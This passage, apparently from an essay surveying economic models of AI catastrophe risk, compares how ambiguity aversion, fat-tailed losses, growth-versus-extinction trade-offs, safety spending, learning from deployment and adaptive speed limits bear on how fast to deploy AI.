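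A short pause in AI training does fairly well on this test, because a developer can resume within days and loses mostly time. A law against further training would be harder to reverse if the danger turned out to be small. Even a short delay is irreversible for people who die of a disease that AI could have helped to cure. So irreversibility favors caution about AI only if the harm from continuing is harder to undo, or much larger, than the harm from waiting.

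### When nobody trusts the probabilities

These calculations all treat F(x) as a belief someone is prepared to act on, even if it is only a guess. Economists call uncertainty without reliable probabilities ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921. Millner, Dietz and Heal, in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, argue that we may know too little about climate impacts to justify assigning them probabilities, and that expected utility may then be the wrong standard of rational choice.

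One alternative keeps the probabilities but adds a dislike of relying on them. Let V₀ be the value of the future if the world stays below the threshold, V₁ its value after a crossing, and h the probability of crossing in the next period. The usual expected value is (1 − h)·V₀ + h·V₁. Lemoine and Traeger replace it with

f⁻¹[(1 − h)·f(V₀) + h·f(V₁)]

where f is a curve that flattens as value increases, so that bad outcomes get extra weight. The policymaker applies this weighting only to the threshold. For better-understood risks, such as the weather in an ordinary year, the policymaker uses the normal average.

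This extra aversion can make the best policy more or less cautious. Suppose V₀ = 1, V₁ = 0 and f(V) = −e^(−2V). An ambiguity-averse person would then pay three times as much as a neutral person for a small further reduction in the hazard when it is 1%, but only three quarters as much when it is 50%. Paying for safety leaves less to live on if the catastrophe happens anyway, so an ambiguity-averse person is less willing to pay when catastrophe is likely.

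In their climate model, the yearly hazard is small, so ambiguity aversion raises the carbon tax, but only modestly. Even extreme aversion raises the tax by about 6% in 2015 and by 7 to 12% in 2050, depending on the type of tipping point, while the possibility of tipping itself raises the near-term tax by around 40%. For AI, this suggests that the size of the hazard matters more than aversion to unreliable probabilities, at least if each deployment step is small. Ambiguity aversion does not reliably favor caution when the choice is a jump to full deployment with a 95% chance of crossing the threshold.

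Worst-case rules go further. A decision-maker considers a set of possible probability distributions, calculates each policy's expected value under the distribution worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the highest result. Vardas and Xepapadeas (2008), in *Model Uncertainty, Ambiguity and the Precautionary Principle*, use such rules for managing endangered species and treat them as a formal version of the precautionary principle.

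Someone still has to decide which distributions belong to the set. In one method, the manager starts from a reference distribution and considers only those within a chosen distance of it. The rule doesn't determine this distance, so choosing it requires a judgment about which fears to take seriously.

When the decision-maker isn't sure of the threshold's average location, the best level under the worst-case rule can depend heavily on the lowest average considered. Suppose D = 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If the lowest average is 0.4, the best level is 0.24, and if it is 0.32, the best level is 0.16. But if it is 0.30, the best level is 1, or full deployment, because a cautious policy then offers so little that it is better to accept the catastrophe and collect all the benefits.

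Dropping the probabilities and judging each deployment level by its worst case doesn't help. For any level x above 0, the worst case is that the threshold lies just below x, which leaves x − D. This is highest at full deployment, so the best choice under this rule is to deploy everything if the loss D is 0.9 and nothing if it is 1.1. A decision-maker can always avoid deploying everything by assuming a larger loss, but the caution then comes from that assumption.

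Not deploying AI also has a worst case, such as a pandemic that AI could have stopped. A worst-case rule that covers only the dangers of deploying it assumes that waiting is safe. Ambiguity about the harm from waiting can therefore favor less caution. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (KeAi, 2025) summarizes a climate study which finds that aversion to ambiguity about climate damage increases the optimal cut in emissions, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting them reduces it.

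## Extreme losses and how much risk growth can justify

So far the loss from a catastrophe, D, has nearly always been a finite number, even if an unknown one. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that under fairly ordinary assumptions the expected loss is infinite, so cost-benefit analysis has no finite loss to weigh against the benefits. He called this result a dismal theorem. The mathematics isn't specific to climate, and Markus Academy (2023), summarizing a seminar with the economist Charles Jones, puts AI in the same class of fat-tailed risks.

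### How an expected loss becomes infinite

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. A common formula for the utility of consumption c is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ, the curvature, sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. At γ = 1 the formula turns into log c, and at γ = 2 it is −1/c. With −1/c, utility can't rise above 0 however rich people get, but it has no lower limit. Someone with a consumption of 1 has a utility of −1, and at a hundredth of that consumption the utility is −100.

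Suppose a catastrophe could cut consumption permanently. There is a 0.1% chance that consumption falls to half, and each further halving is three quarters as likely as the one before. The total chance of a catastrophe is then only 0.4%.

| Consumption left | Probability | Loss of utility | Contribution to the expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| A quarter | 0.075% | 3 | 0.002 |
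| An eighth | 0.056% | 7 | 0.004 |
| About a thousandth (10 halvings) | 0.0075% | 1,023 | 0.08 |
| About a millionth (20 halvings) | 0.0004% | 1,048,575 | 4.4 |

Each row is less likely than the one above but contributes more, because the loss doubles with each halving while the probability falls by only a quarter. The sum therefore grows without limit. If the number of halvings followed a normal distribution, the probabilities would eventually shrink much faster than the losses grow, and the sum would be finite.

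Weitzman expected a tail this fat because anyone who estimates the spread of a normal distribution from a few observations has to allow for the true spread being much larger. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with a fat tail, even though each normal distribution has a thin one. More data thins the tail but never removes it. There are no observations of AI catastrophes, so this step of the argument seems to carry over easily.

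Once the expected loss is infinite, the calculation can't rank most policies. Halving every probability in the table would ordinarily be an enormous improvement, but the expected loss would still be infinite. Plans to deploy AI slowly or recklessly get the same score if both leave the tail in place.

### Three replies

In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), William Nordhaus answered that the theorem requires both a very fat tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that people would pay any amount to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of losing everything. But people drive cars and take dangerous jobs for extra pay, so they must put a finite value on survival.

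A limit on how bad things can get makes the sum finite, but the answer then depends on the limit. If consumption in the example can't fall below about a thousandth of its present level, the gamble is as bad as a certain and permanent loss of 31% of income. If the limit is about a millionth, the equivalent loss is 96%. For an average American, these limits are roughly $55 and 5 cents a year. Nobody could live on either, so we have to decide how bad it would be for everyone to die. Weitzman was aware of this, and his proof includes a quantity much like the value of a life. The expected loss approaches infinity only as that quantity does.

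In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck limited how much an extra dollar can matter to someone who has almost nothing. He found that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one, so the shape of the tail alone doesn't determine how careful to be.

In his 2013 paper *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Antony Millner considered the objection to the utility function the strongest criticism. But he showed that limiting each person's utility doesn't fully solve the problem, because some seemingly reasonable ways of combining people's preferences still make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society.

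Policy can also change the shape of the tail. If a policy made each halving of consumption only 40% as likely as the one before, the expected loss in the example would be finite, so the policy would be better than any that leaves the tail fat. For AI, this would favor measures that stop small failures from growing, such as a cap on how many computers a single faulty system can reach, over measures that only make failures less frequent. This distinction is useful even to people who don't believe in infinite losses.

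### Several catastrophes at once

Finite losses can mislead too, if people assess each danger separately. In *Averting Catastrophes*, published in 2015, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck consider a society that faces several catastrophes and can pay to eliminate any of them. Let w be the share of consumption it would give up forever to eliminate one of them, and τ the share that doing so costs. Taken alone, the project is worthwhile whenever w is larger than τ. With several projects and γ = 2, the society should instead choose the set of projects that maximizes

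[1 + Σ w/(1 − w)] · Π (1 − τ)

where the sum and the product run over the projects it chooses.

Suppose a society would give up at most w = 40% of its consumption to eliminate any one of three dangers (an AI catastrophe, a pandemic or a nuclear war), and eliminating each one takes τ = 25% of consumption. These figures are made up. Each project is worthwhile on its own. Eliminating one danger gives a score of 1.25, two gives 1.31, and all three gives 1.27, so the society should eliminate only two. Those two projects leave it with 56% of its consumption, and giving up another quarter of that hurts more than giving up the first quarter did.

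Slowing down AI gives up some growth to avoid a catastrophe, so the case for it depends partly on what people are giving up to avoid other catastrophes. Those other dangers matter even if nobody acts on them. In Martin and Pindyck's model, people expect to be poorer because of them, so they are more eager to avoid a further loss. Other extinction risks instead weaken the case for slowing down, because surviving AI is worth less if something else would soon kill everyone.

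### Growth against a yearly risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) puts a finite value on survival and asks how much extinction risk faster growth can justify. In his simplest model, a society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by about 10% and brings a 1% risk of extinction, and both the growth and the risk stop when the society switches the AI off. Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so discounting makes no difference.

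He adds a constant to the utility formula, so that death counts as 0 and life has a positive value. To set the constant, he uses American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. Write v(c) for this ratio, g for the growth rate and δ for the yearly risk. One more year of AI adds g·c to consumption, and with probability δ it destroys a year of life worth v(c)·c. The same trade-off applies to every later year, so the society should stop when

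v(c) = g/δ

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. This rule has the same form as the earlier stopping rule for an unknown threshold, except that extra income now loses value as people get richer. The constant risk corresponds to a belief about the threshold under which each step is as dangerous as the last.

The ratio v starts at 6, and how long it takes to reach 10 depends on the curvature of utility. With log utility, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so a 57% increase in consumption is enough.

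| Curvature γ | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society shouldn't run the AI at all, whichever curvature it has, because the ratio g/δ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth more than that. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up", yet moving from 1% to 2% changes the result from 40 years of AI to none.

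Jones doesn't discuss it, but the formula implies that safer AI can leave a society facing more total risk, because the society uses the AI for longer. With log utility, the cumulative hazard at the stopping point is 1 − 6δ/g. Halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% therefore extends the time the society keeps the AI running from 40 years to 140, which raises the total risk worth taking from 33% to 50%. With γ = 2, the same change raises the total risk from 4.4% to 5.3%, and only a much larger improvement lowers it (to 2.6% at a yearly risk of 0.1%).

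Jones also points out that rich and poor people should disagree about how much AI risk to accept. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption (v = 2.5), and would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average has v = 13 and would refuse any yearly risk above 0.8%. The people who decide how fast to develop AI are mostly in the richer group, although they may be much less averse to risk than other rich people.

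### A one-off gamble, and longer lives

In Jones's second model, a society chooses once between adopting AI forever and never adopting it. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI, it either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, an extreme version of what some people call a singularity. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adoption is worthwhile.

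| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 today to 7. A society that otherwise expected no growth would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange. Ordinary growth of 2% would deliver half of that gain anyway, in present value, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1%.

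This limit does not apply to longer lives. A person who already has enough to consume gains little from having more, but gains a lot from living another hundred years. Jones says that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. With his discounting, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more even if nobody gets any richer, which justifies a 25% risk of extinction.

This is probably the best economic argument for accepting substantial risk from AI, but it assumes that AI would double life expectancy and that there is no other way to get the same medical progress. People could easily dispute both assumptions. If slower or narrower AI could deliver most of the cures at a lower risk, the relevant gain would be only the additional benefit of faster or broader AI.

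### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

In April 2026, Growiec and Prettner revised their calculations in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) and reached a much stricter conclusion. P(doom) is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. They assume that AI takes over the economy's main decisions. If its goals match people's, consumption grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. Otherwise, everyone dies immediately.

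With a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, they find that developing this AI is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage has 0.0028%, but the table and the discussion both give 0.28%.) The limit is 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2. They also find that if extinction were certain but delayed, a society with a curvature of 1.5 would develop the AI only if it had at least 196 years before extinction, while 42 years would be enough with log utility. If the danger keeps rising as consumption grows, the society with a curvature of 1.5 should essentially never develop the AI.

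Jones accepts a risk of 4.9% at γ = 2, thousands of times as much as Growiec and Prettner do. The gap is due to the value they place on life, since differences in growth and discounting can't explain one so large. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level at which they set utility to zero. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure for consumption. Jones uses $250,000, which is about 6 times a year's consumption. If Growiec and Prettner used his ratio and kept all their other assumptions, their tolerable risk would be about 16%.

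We can therefore learn little about AI from the 0.28%, which mostly reflects where they placed subsistence. Their results for log utility are less sensitive to that choice, because the ratio there is about 11.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that people with log utility would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so this sacrifice is equivalent to starting from an eighth of today's consumption and reaching every later level of wealth about seven years late. People would still give up at least 10% to remove risks like the low estimate the paper attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, modelled as 1% at once and 1% after 50 years.

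### Growth without AI, and the option to pause

Jones's first model assumes no growth once the AI is off, which makes AI look better than it should. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the risk over time. With almost logarithmic utility, the optimal time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%, the highest yearly risk at which AI is worth starting falls from 1.7% to about 0.6%, so an AI with a yearly risk of 1% is no longer worth using.

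Houlden then lets the society wait before starting AI. He assumes that safety researchers use the time to lower the yearly risk, which begins at 1%, and that AI brings 30% growth once it is running. In his calculations, a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9% raises welfare only if utility is nearly logarithmic, and even then only with a low discount rate or the larger reduction. The gain is at most 3.3%, and the effect is much smaller when utility is highly curved. However, a direct calculation with γ = 2, a discount rate of 2% and the smaller reduction gives a gain of 0.07%, so the claim that such pauses lower welfare is doubtful.

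Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, assuming that each year of waiting lowers the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. He originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and people either discounted the future lightly or had low curvature. In August 2025, he added a correction explaining that his code had found local optimums, pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not necessarily the best overall. New code shows that pausing is best in additional cases, though he left the old table in the post.

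With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%, for example, a society that starts at once should run the AI for 2.4 years, at a total extinction risk of 2.4%. If the yearly risk falls by 20% for every year of waiting, the best pause is about ten years. The society should then run the AI for about nine years, at a total risk of 1%. Its welfare is 2% higher than without the pause. So people who gain little from extra wealth may have good reason to wait, but only if waiting makes AI safer, which is an assumption of this model.

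### How much to spend on safety

Governments and companies can also pay for safety directly. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average US income of about $85,000 a year. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

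The amount people would pay to remove a risk isn't the same as the amount they should spend on it, because spending may not work. Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1%, that half of it is beyond anyone's control, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%, but even that reduction is worth a lot because everyone's life is at stake.

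These assumptions are guesses, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. For example, if only a tenth of the 1% risk were removable, even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit. Optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations. Jones uses this more modest figure in the published chapter, writing that it "can be justified" in most of the cases considered.

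The simulations treat every level of effectiveness, from almost none to almost complete, as equally likely. Nobody has evidence for that range, so the averages are not a forecast of what safety spending can achieve. The results support studying how well safety spending works more strongly than they support any particular budget.

### When later generations count

The spending figures count only people alive today, so the case for spending doesn't depend on concern for later generations, but including them strengthens it. If Jones adds future people equal in number to the present population, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The average over the simulations rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of simulations in which it is best to spend nothing falls from 33% to 15%.

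Its effect on whether to adopt AI is less predictable. It has no effect in Jones's first model, because a larger future multiplies the gains and losses equally. In his second model, Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate. For infinite consumption with γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears, because the society would be risking an almost endless future for a limited gain.

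But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The figure is this high partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population permanently larger. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%. This limit is still very high because the example adds up the happiness of everyone who will ever live, so a future with twice as many people alive at any time is worth twice as much. Someone who cares about average happiness instead wouldn't accept the gamble for that reason.

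In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover. People who hold that view should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

In Growiec and Prettner's results, the effect of the discount rate also depends on curvature. With 30% growth and log utility, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerable risk from 45% to 88%, because the future gains are so large. With a curvature of 1.5, the same change lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. They say that patience makes people more tolerant of an immediate risk, but their table supports this only when utility rises without limit as wealth grows.

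All these limits compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. Someone who gives later generations full weight has less reason to make that comparison, because a short delay gives up very little of a long future. If humanity would otherwise last 100,000 years and every year counted equally, a 20-year delay would give up at most 0.02% of the future's value. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered extinction risk by more than about 0.02 percentage points, even if adopting AI immediately would be far better than never adopting it.

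## Learning by deploying or by waiting

The case for waiting depends on information arriving even if nobody deploys AI. Economists have modelled both this situation and the opposite one, in which people can discover the dangers only by using AI. Unlike most of the threshold theory, these models are about AI.

### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, a disaster will come, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, it arrives at a constant rate of λ per year. From then on, each sector that uses the new technology does damage worth m times its output, so it switches back unless its use is irreversible, which has probability η. Their example of irreversible use is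 chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that students learn less.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, by the same formula that lowers the legacy of the past. A sector should adopt the new technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss:

N − O > μλη·[O/(r − g_O) + (m − 1)·N/(r − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and r is the discount rate. The bracketed term is the loss from being unable to switch back. It consists of the old technology's output, which the sector can no longer produce, and the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

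In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and both technologies start out equally productive. The table applies the rule to these numbers.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors using the new technology if it grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
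| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because a sector that waits can still avoid the damage if the disaster comes, and the least harmful sectors have the least reason to wait. The path is also convex, so adoption accelerates even though society learns less each year. The chance of a disaster falls by 7 percentage points in the first decade and by only about 1 in the fifth. But the tolerable damage from a sector is roughly inversely proportional to that chance, so a fall from 4% to 2% doubles it just as a fall from 20% to 10% does. The later doubling starts from a larger number and therefore lets in more sectors.

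Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier because it soon outperforms the old one. From about year 22, however, its adoption lags behind that of the slower-growing technology, and it takes 59 years to reach every sector instead of 43. The damage grows with the technology, so faster growth makes it much worse to be unable to switch back. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows at 2.6%, and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Waiting forgoes only the current year's gain. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the future becomes so valuable that adoption falls to zero.

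That last step is also a weakness of the example, because a growth rate of 3.8% is very close to the discount rate of 4%, which exaggerates the effect. At the 10% growth that Jones considers, the sums would be infinite and the rule would give no answer.

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that faster growth calls for faster adoption if damage stays at its initial size instead of growing with the technology. By their formula, the new technology then reaches every sector after about 20 years with 2.6% growth and about 10 years with 3.8%. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many of the dangers people fear from AI grow with its capabilities, which is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation.

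Convexity, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, is less robust. It arises when sectors differ in how much damage they would do. If they differ in how much they gain from the technology, learning tends to produce the opposite pattern, with adoption quick at first and then slower. The case for gradual adoption holds under both changes.

Without regulation, firms would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. If each firm counted only the square root of its damage multiple (2 instead of 4, for example), the new technology would reach every sector after about 30 and 40 years instead of 43 and 59. A tax on its use could correct this, but a uniform tax can't change the order in which sectors adopt, and the most harmful sector might adopt first. Disinformation, for example, may be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and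 Lensman therefore suggest barring the most harmful sectors from using the technology until the chance of a disaster is low enough.

The key assumption behind these results is that learning doesn't depend on use. With 2.6% growth, no sector uses the new technology for the first 18 years, yet the chance of a disaster falls from 20% to 9% over that period. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, but this argument is harder to accept when nobody is using the technology at all.

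### Learning from use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that regulators discover harms only through real-world use. Learning then generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse that adoption. In its summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal Economic Policy describes this as turning the precautionary argument "on its head".

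The model, which Gans (2024) set out in a manuscript of the same title, has two periods. Deployment at level x brings a benefit of b per unit. With probability μ, AI is harmful and also does damage of k per unit, where k is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the regulator finds this out after the first period with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely. Without discounting, and provided that a clean first period would justify full deployment in the second, a first-period level of x is worth

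(1 + x)·(b − μk) + μ(k − b)·x

if society can withdraw AI. The second term is the value of learning. With probability μx, the regulator discovers the harm and saves society a net loss of k − b. If deployment is irreversible, this term becomes

μ(k − b)·x·(1 − x)

because the regulator can only protect the part of the economy that hasn't adopted AI yet. At full deployment, the regulator is certain to discover the harm and can do nothing about it.

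The next table uses b = 1 and k = 4. Its last column covers what Gans calls lab learning, in which tests find the harm half the time no matter how widely people use AI.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first level, no learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
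| 27% | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The manuscript's formulas for the cut-offs contain algebra slips, so these figures come from the model's assumptions.)

If deployment is reversible and the regulator learns from it, deploying AI at full scale is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. Without learning, the limit is 25%. The limit is higher with learning because the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out what to do in the second. Learning in the lab gives the regulator no such reason to deploy, and no reason to wait either if deployment is reversible.

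When deployment is irreversible, the effect of learning from use depends on the regulator's initial beliefs. An optimistic regulator who would otherwise deploy everything holds some back so that it can still respond to bad news, while a pessimistic one who would otherwise deploy nothing may deploy a little to learn from the results. So the disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is partly about facts that could be investigated, such as which harms show up in tests.

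Gans expects laboratory tests to work best where the real world behaves like the laboratory, as with many drugs and building materials. The tests are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to AI. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have broad effects once everyone uses it.

Most deployments are partly reversible. A developer can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers within hours, but a company that has dismissed the staff the chatbot replaced may need years to rebuild its workforce. If society could undo a third of the deployment in the 20% row, full deployment would be best again. Gans adds that society needs something to switch to. Military criteria shaped early design choices in nuclear power, and the industry then found it hard to change designs even though others might have been safer. Funding alternatives to the dominant AI method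 would therefore make that method easier to abandon.

Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends something between a pause and full deployment. He says that AI's consequences are likely to be hard to reverse and calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, similarly propose that the regulator either release an algorithm immediately or first test it in a restricted setting and then decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that taxes can't achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects.

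### A speed limit when the developer knows more

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning over time, and assumes the developer has private information. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covers only learning from use.

The developer chooses a deployment level for each period and can never lower it. The technology is either good, in which case society gains more at higher levels, or bad, in which case society loses more. People learn about the technology both by deploying it more widely and by waiting. Anything they could know at one level and date, they also know at higher levels and later dates. Some facts require both wider deployment and more time, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used the technology for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow new evidence to change the meaning of old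 evidence, so the two kinds of learning need not be independent.

The regulator knows no more than the developer. It also doesn't know exactly what the developer wants, only that the developer is more willing to gamble than society is. For example, the developer might be a company that counts all of society's gains but only half of society's losses.

Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator calculates the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It forbids the developer to go above that path and charges nothing for staying on or below it. When new evidence arrives, the regulator recalculates how much further the limit should rise. The limit may stop rising, but it never falls, because the developer couldn't comply if it did.

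Their first theorem is that no other scheme of taxes, fines or caps gives society a better worst-case outcome across everything the developer might know or want. One half of the proof is that the developer might know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no scheme can beat the path the regulator would have chosen itself.

The other half shows that a developer with private information never makes things worse by staying below the limit. Suppose society gains 10 from the next step if the technology is good and loses 20 if it is bad. Society should take the step only if the chance that the technology is good is above two thirds. A developer that counts only half the losses takes it whenever the chance is above one half. If this developer holds back, it must think the chance is below one half, and society would agree. If it thinks the chance is 60%, it wants to take a step that society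 should not take, and the limit is there to stop it. Holding back also keeps open the option of stopping later. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the comparison over time by showing that society gains at least as much from this option, in proportion, as the developer does.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. If the number of possible levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust in the sense of the first theorem.

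The proof first shows that every robust policy must forbid exceeding the limit outright, because some developer would be reckless enough to pay any finite fine. The policy also can't penalize developers for going up to the limit, or a developer with good news might stop too early. The remaining alternatives reward developers for going higher, but once such a reward is in place, the regulator would rather remove it, because without it a developer with bad news would stop sooner. Working backward from the last period, Koh and Sanguanmoo eliminate these rewards until only the plain speed limit remains.

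These theorems support a type of rule but don't determine how strict it should be. To set the limit, the regulator has to solve its own version of the problem while uncertain about damage and probabilities. The model also has only one developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

### Adding a threshold

None of these models has an unknown threshold, so applying them to one is an extrapolation.

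In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster are reassuring because one could have happened in any of them. If a disaster could happen only at a level nobody has reached, people would learn nothing from quiet years at lower levels. Keeping the chance of a disaster at 20% throughout their example removes this learning. With 2.6% growth, adoption then starts after 37 years instead of 18 and never exceeds 70%. With 3.8% growth, it never exceeds 10%. Adoption still starts slowly without learning, but it no longer accelerates until it is complete. Faster growth still lowers adoption in the long run, because that result depends on how damage grows, not on learning.

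Gans's case for faster deployment is more vulnerable to a threshold because, in the model, even limited use has some chance of revealing harm. If the initial chance of harm is 20%, a trial at a deployment level of 0.3 that reveals no harm lowers it to 15%. But if the harm appears only above 0.5, any trial below that level leaves the chance at 20%, and a trial above it would reveal the harm by causing it.

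Gans assumes that withdrawing AI ends the damage, but withdrawing it after the threshold is crossed wouldn't undo an irreversible catastrophe. The ability to withdraw AI is therefore a reason to deploy faster only if the developer gets a warning before reaching the threshold.

The stopping rule can include such warnings. Suppose that with probability w, a clear warning appears just before the threshold and the developer stops in time. Only the remaining share of crossings, 1 − w, does any harm. With the threshold equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and d as the yearly equivalent of the damage, the stopping level becomes

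x = [1 − (1 − w)·d] / (2 − w)

| Chance of a usable warning | Best level, d = 0 | Chance of catastrophe | Best level, d = 1 | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 33% | 0.33 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 9% | 0.82 | 8% |

Reliable warnings justify going much further, but a developer that wrongly expects them can go much too far. With d = 1, a developer that believes a warning is 90% likely goes to 0.82. If there are no warnings, it has an 82% chance of catastrophe and shouldn't have started. Warnings of smaller harms are weak evidence about w, because a catastrophe might come about in a different way. The July attack on Hugging Face may have been a warning of something larger, but other larger dangers may come without one.

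Warnings also give developers a reason to go slowly, which the classical model lacks. A developer that jumps straight to 0.67 gets no chance to see them. Suppose a warning appears 0.05 before the threshold and people need six months to recognize what it means. Only a developer that advances by less than 0.1 a year can still stop in time. The fastest safe pace is the distance from the warning to the threshold, divided by the time people need to understand the warning. Better monitoring would therefore allow a faster pace.

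Whether the regulator learns by deploying or by waiting determines whether Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy limits speed. If survival is the only evidence and crossing the threshold is immediately apparent, the regulator itself would do best to jump to the stopping level and stay there, so the adaptive speed limit becomes a fixed ceiling. The policy limits speed only if the regulator also learns by waiting, for example from warnings that people need months to interpret.

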